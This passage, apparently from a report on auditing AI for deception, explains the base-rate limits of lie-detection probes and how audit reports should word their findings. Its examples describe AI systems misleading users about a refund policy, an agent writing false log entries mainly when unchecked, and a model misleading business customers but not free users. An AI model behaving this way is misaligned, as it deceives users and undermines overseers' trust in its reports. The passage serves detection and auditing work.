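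The reliability of a probe's flags also depends on how common false denials are. If one denial in 1,000 were false, a probe that caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones would be right in only about 4.5% of its flags. An auditor therefore could not conclude from a flag alone that the model lied.

The flag can still affect what the company is responsible for. Once its managers have read a report that recommends further tests, they are aware of a possible problem, and cancelling the tests may be evidence of recklessness. It would be evidence of wilful blindness only if they already thought it highly probable that the model was deceiving people.

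### What an audit report can claim

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they detect something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far beyond current methods. The newer probes perform better, but their results still vary too much between models and personas to support such a claim.

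An audit report should therefore describe the test and its result, and state any conclusion about belief or intent separately. The figures in these examples are invented, except for the probe's error rates.

| Basis of the finding | Wording the evidence could support | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on users | "In 70 of 100 trials, users came away with the same false belief about the refund policy. The system had been trained to increase sales." | "The system wanted to mislead customers." |
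| Behavioural | "In 31 of 100 tests under pressure, the system contradicted an answer it had given consistently without pressure." | "The system lies to customers 31% of the time." |
| Representational | "A probe flagged this denial. On similar denials with known labels, it caught 94% of false ones and flagged 2% of honest ones." | "The system knew that its denial was false." |
| Functional | "False log entries fell from 40 to 5 per 100 when the manager could check them. A fixed habit would not explain this." | "The system is scheming against its operator." |

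An auditor can make a stronger claim when several methods agree. Suppose the agent correctly answers neutral questions about which files it opened, a probe indicates that it represents its log entries as false, and the false entries nearly disappear when the manager can check them. The auditor could then write that deception is the best explanation and list the alternatives the tests ruled out. The methods must be independent. If a probe's training labels came from the model's own answers, its results support those answers less than they seem to.

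A finding of "no deception" is misleading if the detector would have missed half the lies. The auditor should report how many known lies the detector missed, and on which models, personas and topics. An audit of the Bird Labs model that used only the free version could have found nothing wrong, even though the model was misleading business customers.
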